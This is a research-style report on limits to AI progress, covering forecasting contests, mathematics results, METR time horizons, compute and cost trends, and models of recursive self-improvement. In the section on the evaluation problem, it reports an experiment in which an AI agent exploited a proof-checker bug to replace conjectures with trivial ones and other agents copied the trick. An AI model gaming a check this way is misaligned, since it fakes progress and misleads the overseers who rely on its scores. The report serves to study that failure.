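| Season | AI team's score relative to the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
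| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals each still beat every AI system, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still barely holds on these results.

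Two near-ties in a row could mean that people and machines had both learned most of what anyone can know about these questions, or that AI was passing the human level and would be ahead within the next few seasons. In February Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could surpass its professionals by mid-2027. If AI surpasses them but stays only slightly ahead despite much better models, that would be good evidence of low headroom.

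Differences between human forecasters suggest that skill can let them see considerably further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. The Cup's questions covered only about four months, so it didn't test forecasts over several years, where chaos should matter most. One of the start-ups' forecasters thinks human judgement is still better over those longer periods, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

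As in persuasion, much of AI's advantage in forecasting seems to be speed. The Telling the Future article estimates that a week of its author's research would take a language model half an hour. He used to think that judgement gave people an advantage, but now suspects that they often rely on it because the full analysis would take too long. AI forecasts can also be much cheaper, even at equal accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

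### Research mathematics

AI has a lot of room to improve at mathematics, since there is no limit to the number or difficulty of possible theorems, but it quickly nears the top score on tests of mathematical ability. The best score on Epoch AI's hardest test, the research-level problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and later solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the test between them. The test now has almost no points left to gain, so it can't show how good later models are.

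Open problems don't have this ceiling. Genewein and colleagues list several recent AI results on problems that people had not solved. One is a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can become infinite in finite time. Another is a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations. OpenAI has also released hundreds of manuscripts by an AI system.

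The proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture has been written in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, but experts were still examining the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late 2026. OpenAI has warned that its results that haven't been written in Lean could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). A successful check in Lean proves only the statement as someone encoded it, so people still have to confirm that it matches the original problem.

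If even a few of the important proofs hold up, the best mathematicians were not close to a ceiling. How far AI exceeds them is harder to judge. Solving a famous problem is strong evidence of greater ability because many able people had tried it, but a problem that few had attempted may have been within their reach. Some of these results may also come more from searching thousands of possible arguments at once, which most mathematicians can't do, than from deeper insight.

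### The abstraction barrier

That doubt is close to one proposed reason why AI might level off near human ability. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote DeepMind's report, calls it the abstraction barrier. Today's systems learn mainly from human-written text, which already contains concepts such as force, cause and number. He hypothesizes that they can combine such concepts extremely well but can't form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. If so, AI might be superhuman only in speed and memory.

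Genewein and colleagues support this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models receive, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If they are right, high test scores show mastery of what people already know, and progress could slow once AI has absorbed that knowledge.

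The thought experiment is less decisive than it seems, because no person from before Newton's time could have worked out general relativity alone either. Developing the theory took more than two centuries, many scientists and new observations. A fair comparison would give instruments to a large group of AI systems, along with a similar chance to build on one another's results.

Programs that learn a game by playing against themselves are the clearest evidence against a barrier that applies to all learning systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and then searches through their consequences. The search usually finds better moves than the network suggested, so training the network to imitate them makes it stronger. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero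 learns without human games, so human knowledge of strategy can't limit it. Jones's controlled experiments with Hex showed that this kind of training can continue almost to perfect play.

But game programmers supply the board, the legal moves and the definition of winning. Scientists often have to work out which quantities matter before they can state a problem, and success in Go doesn't show that AI can do that. Reinforcement learning gives language models a similar cycle on problems whose answers can be checked. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaEvolve, which has found faster ways to multiply matrices by having a language model propose programs and a computer test them. They also note that models tend to stagnate or get worse when trained on their own output without good selection.

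### The evaluation problem

Developers can select the best attempts only if they can recognise them. The evaluation problem is that people may be unable to score work better than their own, which would leave developers without a signal for further training. If the judges can't tell a brilliant economic policy from a merely plausible one, training on their ratings rewards plausibility. Progress could then level off near the judges' own ability, even if much better performance were possible and the developer had plenty of compute.

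This problem is much smaller in the fields where AI has passed people. The rules of chess determine who won, however well the players understood the game. The proof checker Lean can check a proof too long for anyone to read. Forecasters find out whether they were right once the outcome is known, and start-ups can speed this up by giving an AI system only the information available before some past event and scoring its prediction at once. The persuasion researchers measured how far people changed their minds.

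The record of AI passing people is a biased sample, because we notice that a machine has passed the best humans mainly where results are easy to score. Developers can also train AI most effectively in those fields. Steady progress through human level in chess is therefore weaker evidence about management or medicine, where outcomes take longer to appear and depend on many other causes. This fits Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-term and long-term work, but the difference here is in how well developers can train AI rather than in how much room for improvement each kind of work has.

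Automatic scoring also fails when systems find ways around it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread to other agents, although some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. If the bug had gone unnoticed, the scores could have looked like rapid progress.

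They suggest two ways to keep measuring AI systems that are better than any available judge. Developers could pit AI systems against each other, or have one set problems for another, so that the difficulty rises with the systems' ability. Alternatively, they could measure progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery. Contests give frequent feedback, but winning one shows skill at that contest, not general intelligence. Scientific discoveries are more convincing evidence of general intelligence, but they are rare, so a developer may wait months or years to learn whether a change improved the system.

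## Inputs, scores and costs of frontier AI systems

Chess and forecasting are single skills, but developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable general models at any time, try to improve many skills at once. We can compare how fast the inputs to these systems have grown with how fast the systems have improved. We need to compare running costs separately, because matching an old result has become cheaper while setting a new record has become more expensive.

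### Growth in training compute

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Those two factors multiply to just over five, so most of the growth in compute came from spending more money.

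Better algorithms add to this. If they triple efficiency each year, the effective compute of the largest training runs grows about fifteenfold a year. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the figure at twelvefold. The tenfold estimate in DeepMind's report is therefore conservative for these runs.

### Two measures of the results

One measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by 14 points a year. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The single score doesn't show some differences, such as Astra's lead in mathematics and Fable 5.1's in software engineering.

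The other measure is METR's time horizon. METR has a model attempt a set of mostly software tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success at each task length. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR (2026) estimated in January 2026 that this horizon was 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but 80,000 Hours reports that it now doubles every four months, or grows eightfold a year.

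The table compares these trends with effective compute that grows tenfold a year.

| Measure | Growth per year | Effective compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index | 14 points | ten times as much for every 14 points |
| Horizon, doubling every 196 days (since 2019) | 3.6-fold | horizon to the power 1.8 |
| Horizon, doubling every four months (later readings) | eightfold | horizon to the power 1.1 |
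| Horizon, doubling every 89 days (METR's January estimate since 2024) | 17-fold | horizon to the power 0.8 |

As with Elo ratings, whether returns seem to diminish depends on the choice of scale. Effort looks exponential when capability is measured by the index, but polynomial when it is measured by the horizon, which grows as about the 0.9 power of effective compute if it doubles every four months. After three years at these rates, effective compute would be 1,000 times as large, the index 42 points higher, and the horizon 512 times as long.

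### Why the trends don't isolate the effect of compute

Compute, data, algorithms and research staff all grew together over the period these figures cover, so we can't infer from them what would have happened if only compute had grown. Training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year, yet the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four, so something besides the growth rate of compute must have changed.

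Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the speed-up. Epoch AI finds that the index has risen by only 6 points a year for models that don't use extended reasoning, compared with 14 for the frontier as a whole. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning now uses most training compute, so the compute spent on it can grow only about as fast as the total, and part of the speed-up may not last. Larger pre-training runs still help too. The leading explanation for why Anthropic's Mythos model scored well above the trend is that its pre-training run was much larger.

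After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 on an index of well-defined tasks (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster compute growth wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the change to AI's help with research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

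Researchers infer algorithmic progress from models' scores, so effective compute also partly depends on the results it is supposed to explain. Genewein and colleagues cite a study that found algorithms become six times as efficient each year, twice the rate they use in their own calculation. At that rate, effective compute would grow about 22-fold a year, and the horizon would grow as effective compute to the power of 0.67 instead of 0.9.

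### How reliable is the time horizon?

METR's January suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. Recent models can do most of the tasks, so their time horizons depend on a few of the hardest ones. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. METR's regularly updated list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite.

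The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because the tasks had changed.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without assuming that METR knew those times exactly. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

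Equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have made progress look faster than it was while horizons were in that range. But the horizon kept growing quickly afterwards, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling about every four months.

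In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The eightfold annual growth therefore applies to work with clear measures of success, and we don't know the rate for other work.

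### Shrinking gains on a test with a ceiling

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that returns to AI research are diminishing. He reports that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He takes this as evidence that progress depends on ever larger inputs rather than on AI improving itself.

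A test capped at 100 percent would produce this pattern even if improvement never slowed. GPT-3, released in 2020, scored 43.9 percent, which is odds of about 0.78 to 1 of answering a question correctly. Suppose those odds had then doubled every year.

| Year | Odds of a correct answer | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.78 | 43.9% | – |
| 2021 | 1.57 | 61.0% | 17.1 |
| 2022 | 3.13 | 75.8% | 14.8 |
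| 2023 | 6.26 | 86.2% | 10.4 |
| 2024 | 12.5 | 92.6% | 6.4 |
| 2025 | 25.0 | 96.2% | 3.6 |

The first and last gains in this invented example are close to El Louadi's, although the odds improve by the same factor every year. Measured by odds, returns to spending would have increased, because the odds rose 32-fold while spending rose less than fivefold. Real progress may have slowed, but shrinking gains on MMLU are very weak evidence for that, since they would have appeared whether or not it had.

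Another problem is that the spending figures come largely from PitchBook and CB Insights, which track investment in companies rather than the cost of building the highest-scoring models. Epoch AI's index is a better guide to progress over these years because it links tests of different difficulty, so harder tests can still distinguish between models that score near the maximum on easier ones.

### How much of the improvement comes from compute?

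Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from other causes. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. To deal with the ceiling on scores, they converted each score into the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. They then estimated how this varied with training compute, controlling for developer and release period.

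Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds by 2.2. The compute required therefore grows roughly as the cube of the odds, and doubling the odds takes about 7.6 times as much compute. Differences in compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute.

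They illustrate this with the best models from the beginning and end of the period. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2 percent after a correction for guessing, and GPT-4.5, with about 5,000 times the compute, scored 84.6 percent, an increase of 2.5 in the log-odds. The extra compute alone should have added 2.9, and shared and company-specific improvements another 1.0, but GPT-4.5 performed worse than its compute, developer and release date would predict.

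Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute that a major developer needed to reach a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold. Even within one developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Progress shared by the whole field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period, which is close to DeepMind's estimate of a threefold increase per year.

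This is better evidence than a comparison of trends, but it isn't an experiment. Developers who could afford more compute may also have had better data and staff, and adjusting for each developer's average removes only part of that problem. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study used an outside estimate, although compute remained the main driver at the frontier when models with such estimates were excluded. The study also left out ten reasoning models, and including them made frontier progress appear less dependent on compute.

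Returns also appear to be lower for larger models. Among the 122 models from major developers, ten times the compute tripled the odds in the smaller half, but multiplied them by only 1.6 in the larger half. At the larger half's rate, the compute required would grow as nearly the fifth power of the odds. Each half contained only 61 models, so these slopes are uncertain, but they suggest that the cubic relationship may not continue at larger scales.

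### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how the time horizon would change if developers could only expand compute more slowly. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective training compute, and that algorithms improve as developers spend more compute on experiments. A compute slowdown therefore slows both the growth of training runs and the improvement in algorithmic efficiency. If the past trends reflect a stable power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

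Models within the Llama 3.1 family, or within the Qwen 2.5 family, differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so comparing them comes much closer to showing the effect of compute alone. In these comparisons, the horizon rose roughly as training compute to the power 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute.

This power of 0.45 is about half the 0.9 that the recent trend gives. If it still applied to frontier systems, effective compute would have to grow almost a hundredfold a year to make the horizon grow eightfold. Either developers have recently found much larger efficiencies than is usually estimated, or reinforcement learning has changed the relationship. The model-family evidence is thin, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred many horizons from other tests, and both families are older than the models behind the recent trend.

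Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the forecast, this slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50 percent success from 2029 to 2033. The dates are based on the older seven-month doubling time, so the delay is more useful than the dates. The forecast also assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. When they included human researchers, halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45 percent. The model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute.

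The measured relationship levelled off slightly among the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

### Cheaper results and costlier records

Training costs determine who can build a frontier system, but users pay for inference. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated how much it cost to run models on three tests from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. The number of tokens matters because a reasoning model can have a lower price per token but cost more per answer if its answers are much longer.

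| Test | Yearly fall in the price of a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The range for software is wide enough to include no fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual reduction to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. In an older analysis, Epoch AI found that prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Genewein and colleagues cite Emberson and Roodman's 2026 estimate of an average 13-fold a year across reasoning, mathematics and science tests.

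Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on each test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Record-setting models were larger and reasoned for longer. Suppose a record run costs $100, the cost of a record rises fivefold a year, and the price of a fixed score falls fivefold a year. A year later, a new record costs $500 to run, but a user who needs only the old score can get it for $20.

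Some of the improvement in scores came from this extra spending. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among models offering the best score for their price, GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. Adjusting for price did not change the trend among the seven record-setting models, but seven are too few to separate the effects of time and money. Higher spending explained much less of the progress in mathematics and software.

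Ord expects the cost of longer reasoning to become a serious burden. By Epoch AI's account of his argument, inference lets a model think for longer without making it smarter at each step, so users pay for the many steps of a hard task every time they run it. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any fixed capability falls quickly. Both can be right, because a task may be very expensive when a model first completes it and cheap two years later. The burden then falls mainly on users who always need the newest capability.

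Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of it supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### The cost of reliability

A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, and many employers would need it to be much more reliable. The first published estimates for GPT-5 were a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Its 80 percent horizon would have to grow about 5.5-fold to reach 2 hours 17 minutes.

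If that horizon also doubled every four months, moving from 50 to 80 percent would take about ten months and nearly seven times the effective compute. If the horizon instead grew as the 0.45 power of training compute, as Whitfill and colleagues found within model families, the move would take about 42 times the training compute. It therefore requires much more compute but is feasible on recent trends.

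Models would take much longer to reach the same horizon at a higher success rate. If a model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, its 99 percent horizon would be about one-seventieth of its 50 percent horizon. Raising the 99 percent horizon to the current 50 percent level would take about six doublings, or two years at the four-month rate. The real gap could be larger, because under the same assumption GPT-5's 80 percent horizon would be about 44 minutes, but its actual horizon was 25. In Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, slower compute growth delays a one-month horizon by four years at 50 percent success and by seven years at 80 percent.

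Reliability may also be improving more slowly in actual work than on tests. In his November 2026 post *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam, a critic of hard-takeoff arguments, uses data that OpenAI released about its own research tasks. He argues that the 80 percent horizon on these tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's data would predict. Real tasks are messier than tests, and success is harder to define. The data cover only four months at one company, but they reflect the kind of work that tests can miss.

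Users can sometimes get reliability by paying for more attempts instead of waiting for a better model. If each attempt costs $10 and a computer can check the result for free, a model that succeeds half the time costs $20 per completed task on average, and one that succeeds 80 percent of the time costs $12.50. If an expert has to check each attempt at a cost of $40, those averages rise to $100 and $62.50. The model's price then matters much less than its success rate. Even if the model were free, checking would cost $80 per completed task at a 50 percent success rate.

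## Research effort and AI that improves AI

Much of the growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms, which take researchers' time and experiments to develop. If each improvement takes more research than the last, progress slows unless research effort keeps growing. AI systems that do research could supply some of that added effort, a process often called recursive self-improvement.

### Evidence that research gets harder

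Moore's law is the trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that keeping up this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in output per researcher in other fields.

The productivity of chip research declined steadily but mildly. Chip density doubled about 20 times over 40 years, and each doubling took only about 16 percent more researchers than the one before. Research effort therefore grew roughly as density to the power 0.2, which is polynomial and slower than linear. The growth looks exponential only if progress is measured by the number of doublings.

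Genewein and colleagues argue that AI could easily offset an increase of this size. If AI systems become as capable as human researchers, a company can run 18 times as many within hours by moving computers from other work. If it moves no computers but its effective compute grows tenfold a year, it could run 18 times as many after about 15 months. They note that part of this growth comes from buying more hardware, so a company with a fixed budget would need somewhat longer. Training 18 times as many human researchers would take decades.

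The argument applies only to the thinking part of research, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. Artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. The argument also assumes that AI can do the whole job, since 18 times as many assistants are of little use if they all wait for the same few people to make decisions.

Other writers doubt that extra researchers would help so much. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a complicated system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories to make further progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* applies the same idea to AI research. It predicts that AI will become central to building new models, but that repetition and waste will grow as developers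 add agents and compute, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a broader version of this argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools for further discoveries. The number of scientists and the power of their computers have grown exponentially, yet he thought progress in fields such as physics had been only linear. In a reply the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky broadly accepted this description of recent history, but he blamed the slow progress on human bureaucracies getting in their own way, a problem he didn't expect a unified AI system to have.

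Yudkowsky's explanation is hard to test, and a large group of AI agents might also have coordination problems. A better reply to Chollet is that feedback in science has been weak, because a discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists. But an improvement in AI software can immediately let the same computers run more AI researchers. Chollet's judgement that progress was linear also requires a way to measure the size of discoveries, which nobody has.

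The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) brings several of these objections together. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires growth to accelerate for a long time, and that its supporters haven't given strong enough evidence for such an unusual claim. He points out that ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the whole process, and physical limits eventually apply. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. Whether gains look linear depends on how performance is measured, as with Elo ratings in chess. His demand for evidence is reasonable, but growth could also accelerate briefly and still multiply AI capability many times over before slowing down.

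### When AI supplies the researchers

A growth equation can show when feedback would be strong enough to overcome these obstacles. The economist Charles Jones (not the Jones who studied Hex) published it in 1995:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI software, or how much research AI systems can do on a given set of computers. Ȧ is how fast A rises, and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would raise A by the same percentage every year. When β is positive, that percentage falls as A rises.

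Suppose that no work is duplicated, so λ is 1. Reaching efficiency A then takes total research effort roughly proportional to A^β. If people do the research, L depends on how many of them a company hires. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, L is proportional to A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The equation becomes

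Ȧ = constant × A^(2−β)

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available, so it takes 2^(β−1) times as long. The table below assumes that efficiency starts at 1 and that the first doubling takes one year. In its last row, the total effort required doubles with each unit rise in efficiency.

| Total effort to reach efficiency A | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Growth over time |
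|---|---|---|---|---|
| A^0.5 (β = 0.5) | 0.7 years | 0.5 years | 0.35 years | infinite after about 3.4 years |
| A (β = 1) | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | exponential |
| A^2 (β = 2) | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | linear |
| 2^A | 2.9 years | 27 years | about 3,400 years | roughly logarithmic |

The last two rows match the version of Naam's model in which each AI starts from the level already reached. Polynomial effort is therefore not enough for an explosion. Growth accelerates only if β is below 1, or below λ when researchers duplicate each other's work.

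This scale is less arbitrary than most scales of intelligence, because A measures how much research a set of computers can do. But the equation leaves out any gain in the quality of the researchers. Ord says the equation describes an explosion in efficiency, or in labour, not in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

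### Estimating the returns ratio

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to estimate which side of this threshold AI software is on. They give the example of an AI researcher that starts out writing one paper a month and needs two papers to double its efficiency the first time. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

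The returns ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles, and it equals λ/β in the growth equation. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Researchers can estimate it before AI automates any research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research effort has grown.

The table gives the central estimates that Forethought collected. The last column is one divided by the ratio.

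| Field | Returns ratio | Effort grows as efficiency to the power |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of training data | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 0.25 |
| AI chips | about 5 | 0.2 |

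The figure for AI chips agrees with the rough power of 0.2 for Moore's law, so Moore's law, the standard example of research getting harder, has a returns ratio well above 1. The software figures are less certain. The estimate for image recognition has a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4 and measures effort by the number of researchers in the field. The estimate for algorithms in general is very rough. It divides a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

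Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these studies leave out. Counting better ways of using a trained model, as well as better training, might raise the ratio by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might raise it by another factor of two, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario where computing hardware stops growing. These adjustments are informed guesses, and the final range includes both accelerating and slowing progress.

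Progress could be fast even with a ratio below 1. If software efficiency first doubles in 30 days and the ratio is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings give a roughly 30-fold gain in under a year, after which progress is much slower. With a ratio of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Does research need more computing power?

The main objection to these estimates is that software improved while developers' computing power was growing rapidly, and researchers need compute to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If experiments drove the progress, more AI researchers would achieve little without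 more chips.

The estimated ratio depends heavily on whether effort includes this compute. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year. If effort means staff and grows 2.5-fold, the returns ratio is 1.2. If effort instead grows as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year, the ratio is 0.9. The first ratio implies acceleration and the second a slowdown, although both assume the same rate of progress.

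Forethought gives several reasons why fixed hardware might not stop progress. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Developers can also use scaling laws to learn from small experiments, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could catch design errors before an experiment starts and stop it once they had learned enough. They could also focus on work that needs little compute, such as better software for running a finished model.

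These replies show that researchers could adapt, but not that they could keep up the same pace. Small experiments might miss algorithms that help mainly in very large training runs. Forethought also notes that when compute grows, researchers can pick the easy improvements at each new scale, but with fixed compute they would run out of new scales. To estimate how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, economists have studied how companies respond to changing prices, but the results are inconclusive, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

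In practice, compute wouldn't stay fixed, because more capable AI brings in money that can buy more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this economic feedback with feedback between fields of research. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The six-year figure depends on recent trends in AI continuing, so it is more an illustration of how strong the combined feedback is than a forecast.

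### Efficiency and capability

The growth equation also treats AI researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

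Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many necessary tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, AI spreads the same total amount of labour over more tasks. When compute and the number of people are fixed, progress can keep accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

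Each condition has its own returns ratio, which must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the work AI does per unit of compute grows about 2.5-fold each year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 1.07. Each doubling of total research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required factor of two.

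Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, using data on how long 96 of METR's tasks take skilled people. If AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. Better software accounts for an estimated 46 percent of the horizon's growth, and more compute accounts for the rest. After allowing for how much the unautomated tasks slow research, the capability ratio is 3.45.

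Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges and found the following.

| Condition | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio above 1 | 56% |
| Capability ratio above 1 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, because efficiency had the lower ratio in 80 percent of draws. The share of draws in which both conditions held rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Four estimates of this growth range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year, so better data on it would help more than better data on all the other quantities combined.

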